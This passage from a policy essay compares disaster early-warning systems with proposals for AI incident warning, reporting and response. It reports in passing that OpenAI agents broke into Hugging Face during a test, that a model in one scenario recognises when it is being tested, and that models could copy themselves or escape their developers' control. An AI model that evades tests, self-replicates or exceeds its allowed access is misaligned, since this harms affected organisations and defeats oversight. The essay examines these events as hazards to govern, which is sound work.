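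| Phase | Some of the measures proposed for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, with safety measures attached; direct channels between developers and government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests of models; monitoring for suspicious requests and for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restricting or suspending a dangerous model; reporting to the authorities, the public or both |
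| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame; exercises based on past incidents and near misses |

The first two phases depend on what the paper calls a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a developer lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and commits in advance to specific safeguards if a test shows that a model has one of them. Aid agencies use the same kind of trigger for droughts. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require these policies, and tests for catastrophic risks, before they let a company offer a model to the public.

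Regulators could do this through an existing security assessment. Since 2023, providers of AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass this assessment and register their models. The current standard covers 31 risks, mostly to do with content, discrimination, fair business and individual rights. A draft from February 2024 also mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological and chemical weapons, so extending the assessment would not be a major change.

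The argument for making the policies compulsory is strong. A developer that sets its own threshold and bears the consequences of crossing it has an incentive to move it, and voluntary policies have a poor record. Twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying it could not solve a collective problem alone.

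However, the checkpoint applies only to services for the public, which leaves a large gap. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing models at set intervals throughout development, but refusing to register a model would not help if the model had already escaped.

They also compare tests of AI models with the instruments that give early warning of earthquakes. This slightly overstates what the tests can do. A seismometer records an earthquake that has begun, while a test estimates what a model could do if somebody misused it or lost control of it, which is closer to drawing a flood map. The system in Wasil and colleagues' scenario can also recognise a test, whereas measuring an earthquake doesn't change it.

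Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal mainly covers the first two phases and can miss dangers nobody has thought to test for. They compare their priorities to being more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. China's official guidelines from September 2025 cover the later phases. They are not law, but they sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and set out how service providers should respond.

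### The OpenClaw warnings

China has issued public warnings about OpenClaw, a free AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. It spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned through a database it runs that the agent might take unauthorised actions because of misleading instructions, bad settings or a malicious takeover. In March the national computer emergency team added that it could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and a state-backed industry alliance advised organisations to monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour and shut it down as soon as they found any.

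This was a modest hazard, and a government can much more easily get people to stop using a program when it employs them. But the warnings named the product, described what could go wrong and included an instruction that an ordinary office could follow.

| | Who decides | Trigger | Power | Advice to those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Unclear | None published | Testing by agreement; inspection if the bill passes | None yet |
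| Easterly's council | One White House official | Weekly judgement | Order tests, convene a response, alert the president | None; assessments are classified |
| Zhang and colleagues' proposal | Developers, then regulators | Thresholds set in advance | Refuse registration, restrict access | Optional |
| OpenClaw in China | Central regulators | No published threshold | Restrict use in state bodies | Monitor the agent and shut it down |

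### Would a kill switch help?

Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers, such as an AI "kill switch", in September 2026. In the United States, a bill to require a kill switch has support from both parties and some of the industry, and Governor Newsom's office wants California to be able to order emergency shutdowns.

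A ministerial kill switch would be useful if a company knew its model was doing harm and refused to stop it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI could switch off its agents but didn't yet know what they had done, so nobody could have told a minister with that power which company to call.

The switch would also be useless against a downloadable model like GLM-5.3. If thousands of clinics and businesses used a model, turning it off would cause another emergency. Officials would need to know in advance who depends on which models, and that risk knowledge takes months to collect.

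### What the companies rehearse

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are also privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expect a cyberattack, most likely one that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

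The exercises Curi describes are mostly about managing the reaction. The planners imagined a revolt by the public and politicians, and assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. The work focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". Executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws Congress would turn to after a catastrophe.

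Explaining AI to legislators before an emergency has some value, because a frightened legislature that doesn't understand it could easily pass a bad law. But the companies have an obvious interest in what Congress learns, and none of this would restore the water supply. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" without treating them as inevitable. That could include practising how to contain an attack, though the company gave no details. Anthropic declined to comment.

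Governments have done some paper exercises. In July 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios of how AI might develop, so that officials could check whether their policies would hold up in each (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). This is a sensible way to test a policy, but it doesn't show whether a hospital's duty officer would know what to do in an emergency at night.

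A drill aimed at limiting harm could be based on the Hugging Face intrusion. The organisers would tell a hosting company that an unknown agent was inside its servers, and give an AI company an ambiguous alert about one of its tests. They would then measure how long the two companies took to find each other, how long the AI company took to stop the test, and when the first hospital using the hosting company's services heard about the intrusion. In the real case, the two companies took more than a week to find each other. If the exercise also cut off phones and card payments, local officials would learn whether they could still reach people and whether they had useful information to give them.

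## Where the warnings failed, and whether the model suits AI hazards

The table shows which of the four elements worked and which failed in each of the main cases. The marks are rough judgements, and some are arguable.

| Case | Risk knowledge | Monitoring and forecasting | Dissemination | Response capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola cyclone, 1970 | Broke: residents had never seen such a surge | Partly held: forecasters saw the storm but not its strength | Held: over 90% knew | Broke: very few shelters |
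| Cyclone Sidr, 2007 | Held | Held | Partly held: 78% heard a warning | Partly held: 33% evacuated |
| Somalia, 2011 | Held | Held | Partly held: bulletins reached donors but said little about deaths | Broke: the money came late |
| Ahr valley, 2021 | Broke: the statistics left out the worst floods | Partly held: good for rain, poor for the river | Broke: advice about cellars and drains | Broke: the district acted too late |
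| Valencia, 2024 | Partly held: a dry street looked safe | Partly held: the gauge worked, but the emails stopped | Broke: the alert came at 20:11 | Broke: officials were unsure of their powers |
| Kisumu, 2024 | Partly held: no detail below county level | Partly held: no time or depth for the flood | Broke: "higher ground" had no address | Broke: no evacuation centre |
| Nepal avalanche, August 2026 | Broke | Broke | Partly held: late and vague | Partly held: people improvised |
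| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Partly held: experts expected such an attack | Partly held: alerts before the attack, none during it | Broke: the companies at risk heard nothing | Broke: the test continued |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Held | Held | Partly held: large firms came first | Partly held: 12% of reported flaws patched |

Monitoring failed completely in only one of the nine cases, while response failed completely in six and did not fully work in any. Usually somebody knew enough to act, but the failure came afterwards, in a message about drains, an alert that nobody sent or a test that nobody stopped.

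These cases can't show how often warnings fail, because most of them are examples of failure. When a warning works, there is often no disaster and no inquiry. This also makes the response column look worse than it should. Few people study a flood that forecasters missed but everyone happened to escape, so the response fell short in nearly every well-documented case. Response is also the last step, so people blame it for earlier faults. Many people in the Ahr valley stayed at home because the messages were poor, and with clearer messages the same households might have looked well prepared.

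### An avalanche that the flood gauges missed

At 8:37 on the morning of 26 August 2026, a slab of rock and glacier ice broke off Langtang Lirung, a mountain in northern Nepal, and fell into a stream that feeds the Bhote Koshi river. According to Waidyanatha's reconstruction in *Nepal's Bhotekoshi Disaster* (2026), the debris reached the border crossing with China, about 20 km away, in roughly seven minutes, an average of 170 km/h. Nepal Police had counted 1,457 dead and 4,720 missing by 10 October. On 27 November a government committee recommended declaring 3,915 missing people dead (Peoples' Review, *Govt asked to declare 3,915 missing in Bhotekoshi flood dead*, 2026). If none of their bodies had already been counted, the toll is about 5,400.

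The river's automatic gauge at the border recorded a low and falling level of 1.62 metres at 8:40, and the flood destroyed it before the next ten-minute reading. Two more gauges failed when the water was at 3.8 and 3.55 metres, both below the amber warning level, as Belbase (2026) explains in *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system*. The first gauge to record a level above any warning threshold was about 100 km downstream, at 11:20. At the last gauge, Devghat, the river peaked below amber, at a flow that occurs there every two or three years.

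Flood forecasters learned of the disaster by phone at 9:00 and sent the first texts at 9:15. The message told people to "remain on high alert" but did not say where the danger was, when it would arrive or what to do. Belbase reports that 679,295 texts went out within a minute. Waidyanatha estimates that they went out at about 200 a second, which means sending them all would take 57 minutes. Perhaps the forecasters passed the texts to the phone companies within a minute, and the companies took longer to deliver them. At Waidyanatha's rate, almost a third of the texts would still have been waiting at 9:54, when the flood killed its last victims about 70 km downstream.

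Rajendra Dawadi, the headmaster who evacuated 900 pupils, acted on other information. Ganguly and Saaliq (2026), in *This principal in Nepal evacuated 900 students*, report that the school's accountant rushed in with a warning, a teacher received another by phone, and a parent came to fetch her child. Dawadi rang the bell, sent everyone uphill and told bus drivers to stop only in safer places. Two members of staff did not get out and were still missing days later. Dawadi told the BBC that a false alarm would have meant losing only "a single day's classes", according to The New Daily's *Headmaster saved 900 lives in Nepal floods* (2026). With so little to lose, even a small chance of a flood justified leaving.

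Belbase credits the official texts for this evacuation, but Dawadi told Reuters that the school received no official alert. The texts may still have helped indirectly, if some of the people who passed on warnings had received one.

It is debatable whether Nepal should have foreseen the glacier collapse. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (2026) calls it "a knowable risk" that went unmonitored for years. The glaciologist Miriam Jackson, quoted by Chaitanya (2026) in *Nepal floods disaster exposes blind spot in Himalayan glacier risk assessment*, says that such collapses are much harder to predict than floods from glacial lakes, on which scientists and governments had concentrated. Both claims can be true, because people could have known that such collapses happen without knowing which slope would fail or when. The University of Manchester's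 *Himalayan hazards are becoming more complex* (2026) reports that a study of a similar flood in India in 2025 had already argued that warning systems largely ignored the hazard.

The gap in risk knowledge caused the gap in monitoring. Engineers had set the warning levels for monsoon rain, which raises a river over hours, so warnings depended on the water's height and not on how fast it was rising. The seismic signal also looked at first like a small earthquake. Belbase proposes a second trigger for an abnormally fast rise, which would cost little because the gauges already collect the data. This trigger would have helped towns far downstream but not those near the border, where the flood destroyed the gauges between readings.

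Nearer the source, officers could make a phone call whenever a reading is missing. An officer who rang the border when the 8:50 reading failed to arrive might have learned of the flood ten minutes earlier. If a gauge misses 1% of its readings for ordinary reasons, this rule would lead to one or two unnecessary calls a day for each gauge. That rate of false alarms is tolerable for phone calls but not for public alerts.

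A good instruction, such as "Leave the riverside now and climb", would also have worked without a correct diagnosis, because it suits any kind of flood. Saswata Sanyal of ICIMOD, a research centre for the region's mountains, says in Dialogue Earth's *‘There was a gap between alert and action’ in Nepal floods* (2026) that people received texts but did not know where to go. Many were pilgrims, tourists or migrant workers, and some may have expected an ordinary flood. Sanyal thinks people just below the collapse had almost no chance, but that clearer warnings could have saved more of those further away.

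The committee that recommended declaring the missing people dead also approved a plan to bring warnings to every community by 2030–31 (2087 in the Nepali calendar), about three years after the UN's deadline.

AI laws can have the same weakness as Nepal's gauges, because a serious event can fall below their thresholds. The gauge at Devghat stayed green throughout Nepal's deadliest flood in recent history, and California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold for a report.

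### Risk knowledge: a few quiet years prove little

Hydrologists had 75 years of readings for the Ahr at Altenahr, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. If the yearly chance of an event never changes, the highest chance still consistent with *n* years without one, at the usual 95% level, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 75 years without an event, this gives 3.9%, or about one event every 25 years. For four years, it gives 53%. Four years without an AI catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence of how likely one is. The calculation also assumes a constant chance, which is doubtful because models keep changing.

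Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI harms often cross the boundaries between categories that other warning systems rely on. For instance, a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety procedures. Institutions for nuclear safety and infectious disease also had decades to learn from accidents, but learning about AI that way could cause far too much harm.

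But a long record can also mislead. The Altenahr readings left out the worst floods, and Nepal's thresholds were for the wrong kind of flood. Much of risk knowledge is also about exposure, which planners can study before anything has happened. A health ministry can find out today which hospitals depend on a particular AI model and which could work on paper for a week.

Tests of what models can do fill some of the remaining gap. Under the European code of practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, companies also estimate when they might build models that exceed their highest current level of risk. These forecasts are meant to give authorities time to prepare, but companies have reasons to keep them vague.

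In York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards*, the disaster-management scholar Ali Asgary proposed adding AI to the charts emergency planners use to rank hazards by frequency and consequence. This would put AI on the agenda of local governments that have never considered it, but planners would have to guess the frequency.

Mengesha's proposal depends less on guessing probabilities. A public authority would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan setting out what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps between the plans. Mengesha draws on experiments in which players must jointly pay to prevent a disaster. When players don't know how much money is needed, they stop contributing, partly because each expects the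 others to hold back. Seeing one another's plans might give organisations some confidence that the others would do their part.

Filing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they fail to act. Even without bonds, comparing plans could reveal basic faults, such as an AI company and a hosting company each expecting the other to call first.

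### Monitoring: the companies own the instruments

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that, for most kinds of incident, AI developers are almost the only people who can see the hazard early, and that they have the least incentive to report it. A river authority, by contrast, usually has little to gain from hiding a flood. Developers also see only part of the hazard. A company may notice its model helping someone with a weapon but not what that person does next, while the police may find the weapon without knowing about the conversation.

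This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, but outsiders can also detect some hazards themselves, as Hugging Face did with the intrusion. Victims' reports come late, because the hazard has already reached them, but they can still give the next victim lead time. Outsiders also see things that no developer can. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors identified a Russian influence campaign that used AI, and that even perfect data sharing between AI companies would not have revealed it.

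Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tried them on ten real incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. They also picked the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the exercise is better for finding faults in the criteria than for showing how well they work.

One of the three discarded incidents deserves more attention. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because AI did not cause the attack, but the cause hardly matters for an early warning system. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's systems detected a danger and nobody passed the warning on.

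Several modest thresholds are less likely than one very high threshold to miss an unfamiliar event, though they also produce more reports for officials to read. California's law sets its threshold for catastrophic risk so high that a hack harming 10,000 people falls below it, in an example from Gomez and colleagues. The EU's rules for computer failures in finance use several lower thresholds, including whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. They also require firms to add up incidents with the same cause.

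### Dissemination: when publishing a warning helps attackers

Unlike a flood forecast, which doesn't affect the flood, a public warning about a software flaw may lead a hacker to exploit it. Whether a public warning helps therefore depends on how many of the people at risk can act on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 clinics use software with an unfixed flaw, and that attackers who already know about the flaw will break into 10% of the clinics. A public warning lets some clinics disconnect the software but doubles the break-in rate at the rest.

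| | No public warning | Warning, 600 clinics disconnect | Warning, 400 clinics disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics still exposed | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Share of those broken into | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Break-ins | 100 | 80 | 120 |

The same message prevents 20 break-ins in one case and causes 20 in the other. The Red Cross advises building response capability before sending warnings. This matters even more for software than for floods, because a warning that people can't follow can cause break-ins but doesn't make floodwater rise.

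The recipients are often organisations, which are in some respects easier to reach than households because they have addresses, suppliers and sometimes staff on duty all night. Mengesha describes how the United States assigns a lead federal agency to each sector of critical infrastructure, with permanent channels to the companies that run it. An AI company could send a confidential warning through those channels without finding each waterworks itself.

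The smallest organisations resemble the last-mile communities in the disaster literature. A clinic whose receptionist also looks after the computers may receive a technical bulletin in a language nobody there reads well, from a sender nobody there has heard of. Asking a few such clinics what they could do with a warning would be a sensible part of designing one.

### Response: stopping the hazard at its source

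People-centred warning assumes that people at risk can protect themselves, but most households can do nothing about an AI model in a distant laboratory, so telling them that a dangerous model exists would mostly frighten them.

Households would have more to do once the harm took a familiar form. A household facing a cyberattack that cuts off power and card payments needs much the same stored water, torches and cash as before a storm. People whose bank has leaked their data can change their passwords. Public warnings make most sense at that stage, when people can be told what to do. But if every earlier warning is kept secret, people can't use their influence as voters and customers to put pressure on a company over a danger they haven't heard of.

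Early warning is still more promising for AI than for cyclones, because the developer can often halt the hazard, at least while the model is on the developer's own computers. This also puts the last mile inside the company. OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, like a Bangladeshi household before Sidr, had received the warning and had to decide whether acting on it was worth what they would give up. In a laboratory, the equivalents of a distant shelter, cattle and distrust are probably who is allowed to stop a test, how much a stopped test sets the team back and whether anyone gets into trouble for a false alarm.

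AI developers will not prevent every harm, and many organisations will have to work together to respond to the rest. After the poorly coordinated international response to the 2004 tsunami, humanitarian agencies set up "clusters", in which one agency leads on each kind of need, such as water or shelter. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a humanitarian worker, suggests that AI planners borrow from arrangements like this. With a similar system, a hospital that lost its computers would at least know which organisation to call.

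### Which AI hazards fit the model

The people-centred early warning model best suits software attacks on flaws with known patches, because somebody can find the flaw before attackers do, the warning has a clear recipient, and the protective action is specific. Glasswing showed that the weak point is the capacity to write and install patches, which more money and staff could increase.

AI-aided biological threats fit the early warning model in two stages. Before an attack, an AI developer may see someone seeking help with a pathogen. The useful warning then goes to the police or a security service, not the public. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before any harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the cause and the result. This hazard meets all three conditions. If a pathogen spreads, the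 existing system for epidemics takes over, and hospitals need the same beds and vaccines whether or not AI was involved.

One of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison. They discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That rule is reasonable for a record of AI incidents, but a warning system can't wait to establish what an AI contributed before telling the police.

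How well the early warning model suits loss of control depends on where the AI is running. While its developer can still switch it off, an early alert is extremely valuable. If the AI has copied itself onto other people's computers, the situation is more like Nepal's avalanche, with little lead time, no record of similar events and no certainty about what the first signals mean. Mengesha describes a difficult case in which an AI escapes but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.

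Giving the all-clear would also be difficult. Gomez and colleagues separate containing an incident from regaining control, repairing the affected systems and undoing the effects on society. The distinction mattered in the Hugging Face case, where a later model used material that earlier agents had left behind. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that companies and governments will give AI systems more critical work, including in defence. That would make switching them off more disruptive and could make officials hesitate longer.

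The early warning model suits slow social harms least. Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions" because they continue across a large population without a clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for crises such as psychosis or mania. Treating this as an emergency would mean a permanent alert, while setting the threshold higher would exclude half a million people from the warning system.

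They propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Suppose a company checks a million users a week and normally finds 700 who meet an agreed definition. Chance would typically move that count by about √700, or 26. The company might set its limit at about 780, which is three times that distance above 700, and have to report any higher count. A product change that raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.08% would produce about 800 cases and trigger a report.

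A slow increase could escape this rule. If the rate grew by 1% a month and the company kept resetting its baseline, the count would double in about six years without ever triggering a report. A fixed baseline set by an outside body would prevent this. But a steady 700 cases would still never trigger a report, even though those people would be harmed. Similarly, most of the deaths in Somalia's recent droughts occurred below the famine threshold. Slow harms probably need regular public statistics and ordinary product regulation more than warnings.

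### Four designs from other fields

Other warning arrangements, built for hazards that cross borders or come from factories, laboratories or software, divide the duties differently.

| Design | Who must notify whom | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | The state where the accident happened tells states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Each affected state protects its own people |
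| International Health Regulations | States tell the World Health Organization (WHO), which informs other states | States, with WHO's advice |
| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer, and later the public | The maintainer writes a patch and users install it |
| EU industrial accident rules | The operator tells the authorities | The operator first, then the authorities |

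Governments adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. Workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout on 28 April, two days after the explosion and before the Soviet Union had told anyone abroad. The convention requires governments to notify those who may be harmed, which the AI laws in California, the EU and New York don't. This duty also covers a radioactive release that is likely but hasn't happened. Mengesha credits the IAEA with a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so that governments don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

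The convention relies on states to admit accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no country reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to harm health, so the convention may not have required a notification, but the episode shows how easily a government can stay silent. Under an AI version, a government also couldn't notify others of an incident until the company involved understood it, and OpenAI took nine days to discover what its agents had done.

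The health regulations give a country 24 hours to notify WHO once it has assessed that an event may be an international emergency. Some diseases, including smallpox and SARS, require notification even for a single case. Gomez and colleagues applied this idea to AI. Their criteria would require immediate escalation if a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, its weights were stolen or its developer lost control of it, whether or not anyone had been hurt. WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. A similar power would be useful for AI, because outsiders have repeatedly found things that companies missed.

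Prompt notification has not always led to prompt action. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. Countries can also be punished for notifying. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. A company that expects similar punishment for reporting a near miss will be tempted to classify it as something else.

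Coordinated disclosure solves a problem that the other three mostly don't have, by telling the person who can fix a flaw before the people who might exploit it hear of it. The publication deadline then puts pressure on a slow maintainer, but disclosure can't make users install the patch. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, and British health officials told hospitals to install the patch. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Disclosure also depends on a maintainer who can fix the flaw, and no maintainer can remove a dangerous ability from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

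The EU's industrial accident rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in July 1976. The authorities took about two weeks to begin evacuating the worst-hit area. Under the present rules, operators of the most dangerous sites must work out what could go wrong, keep an emergency plan and give the authorities the information they need to plan for the surrounding area. People nearby must receive instructions in advance without having to ask.

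Both the safety studies and the warnings have sometimes failed. In 2001 an explosion in a warehouse at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse killed 31 people. The safety study had not considered such an explosion there. When a chemical plant in Rouen caught fire in the early hours of 26 September 2019, the authorities took about five hours to sound the sirens.

This is still the closest match for a model under test, because the operator owns the instruments and can stop the hazard. California already requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, which covers part of what the Seveso rules ask of an operator. It does not require a plan for people outside the company, which would be harder to write for AI. A chemical company can deliver leaflets to every house within a set distance, but an AI company's neighbours are whichever organisations its agents can reach over the internet. Hugging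 Face learned that it was one of them only after the break-in. The company can't list them all, but it could start with the hosting services, cloud providers and software libraries that its agents use most, and exchange phone numbers that somebody answers at night.
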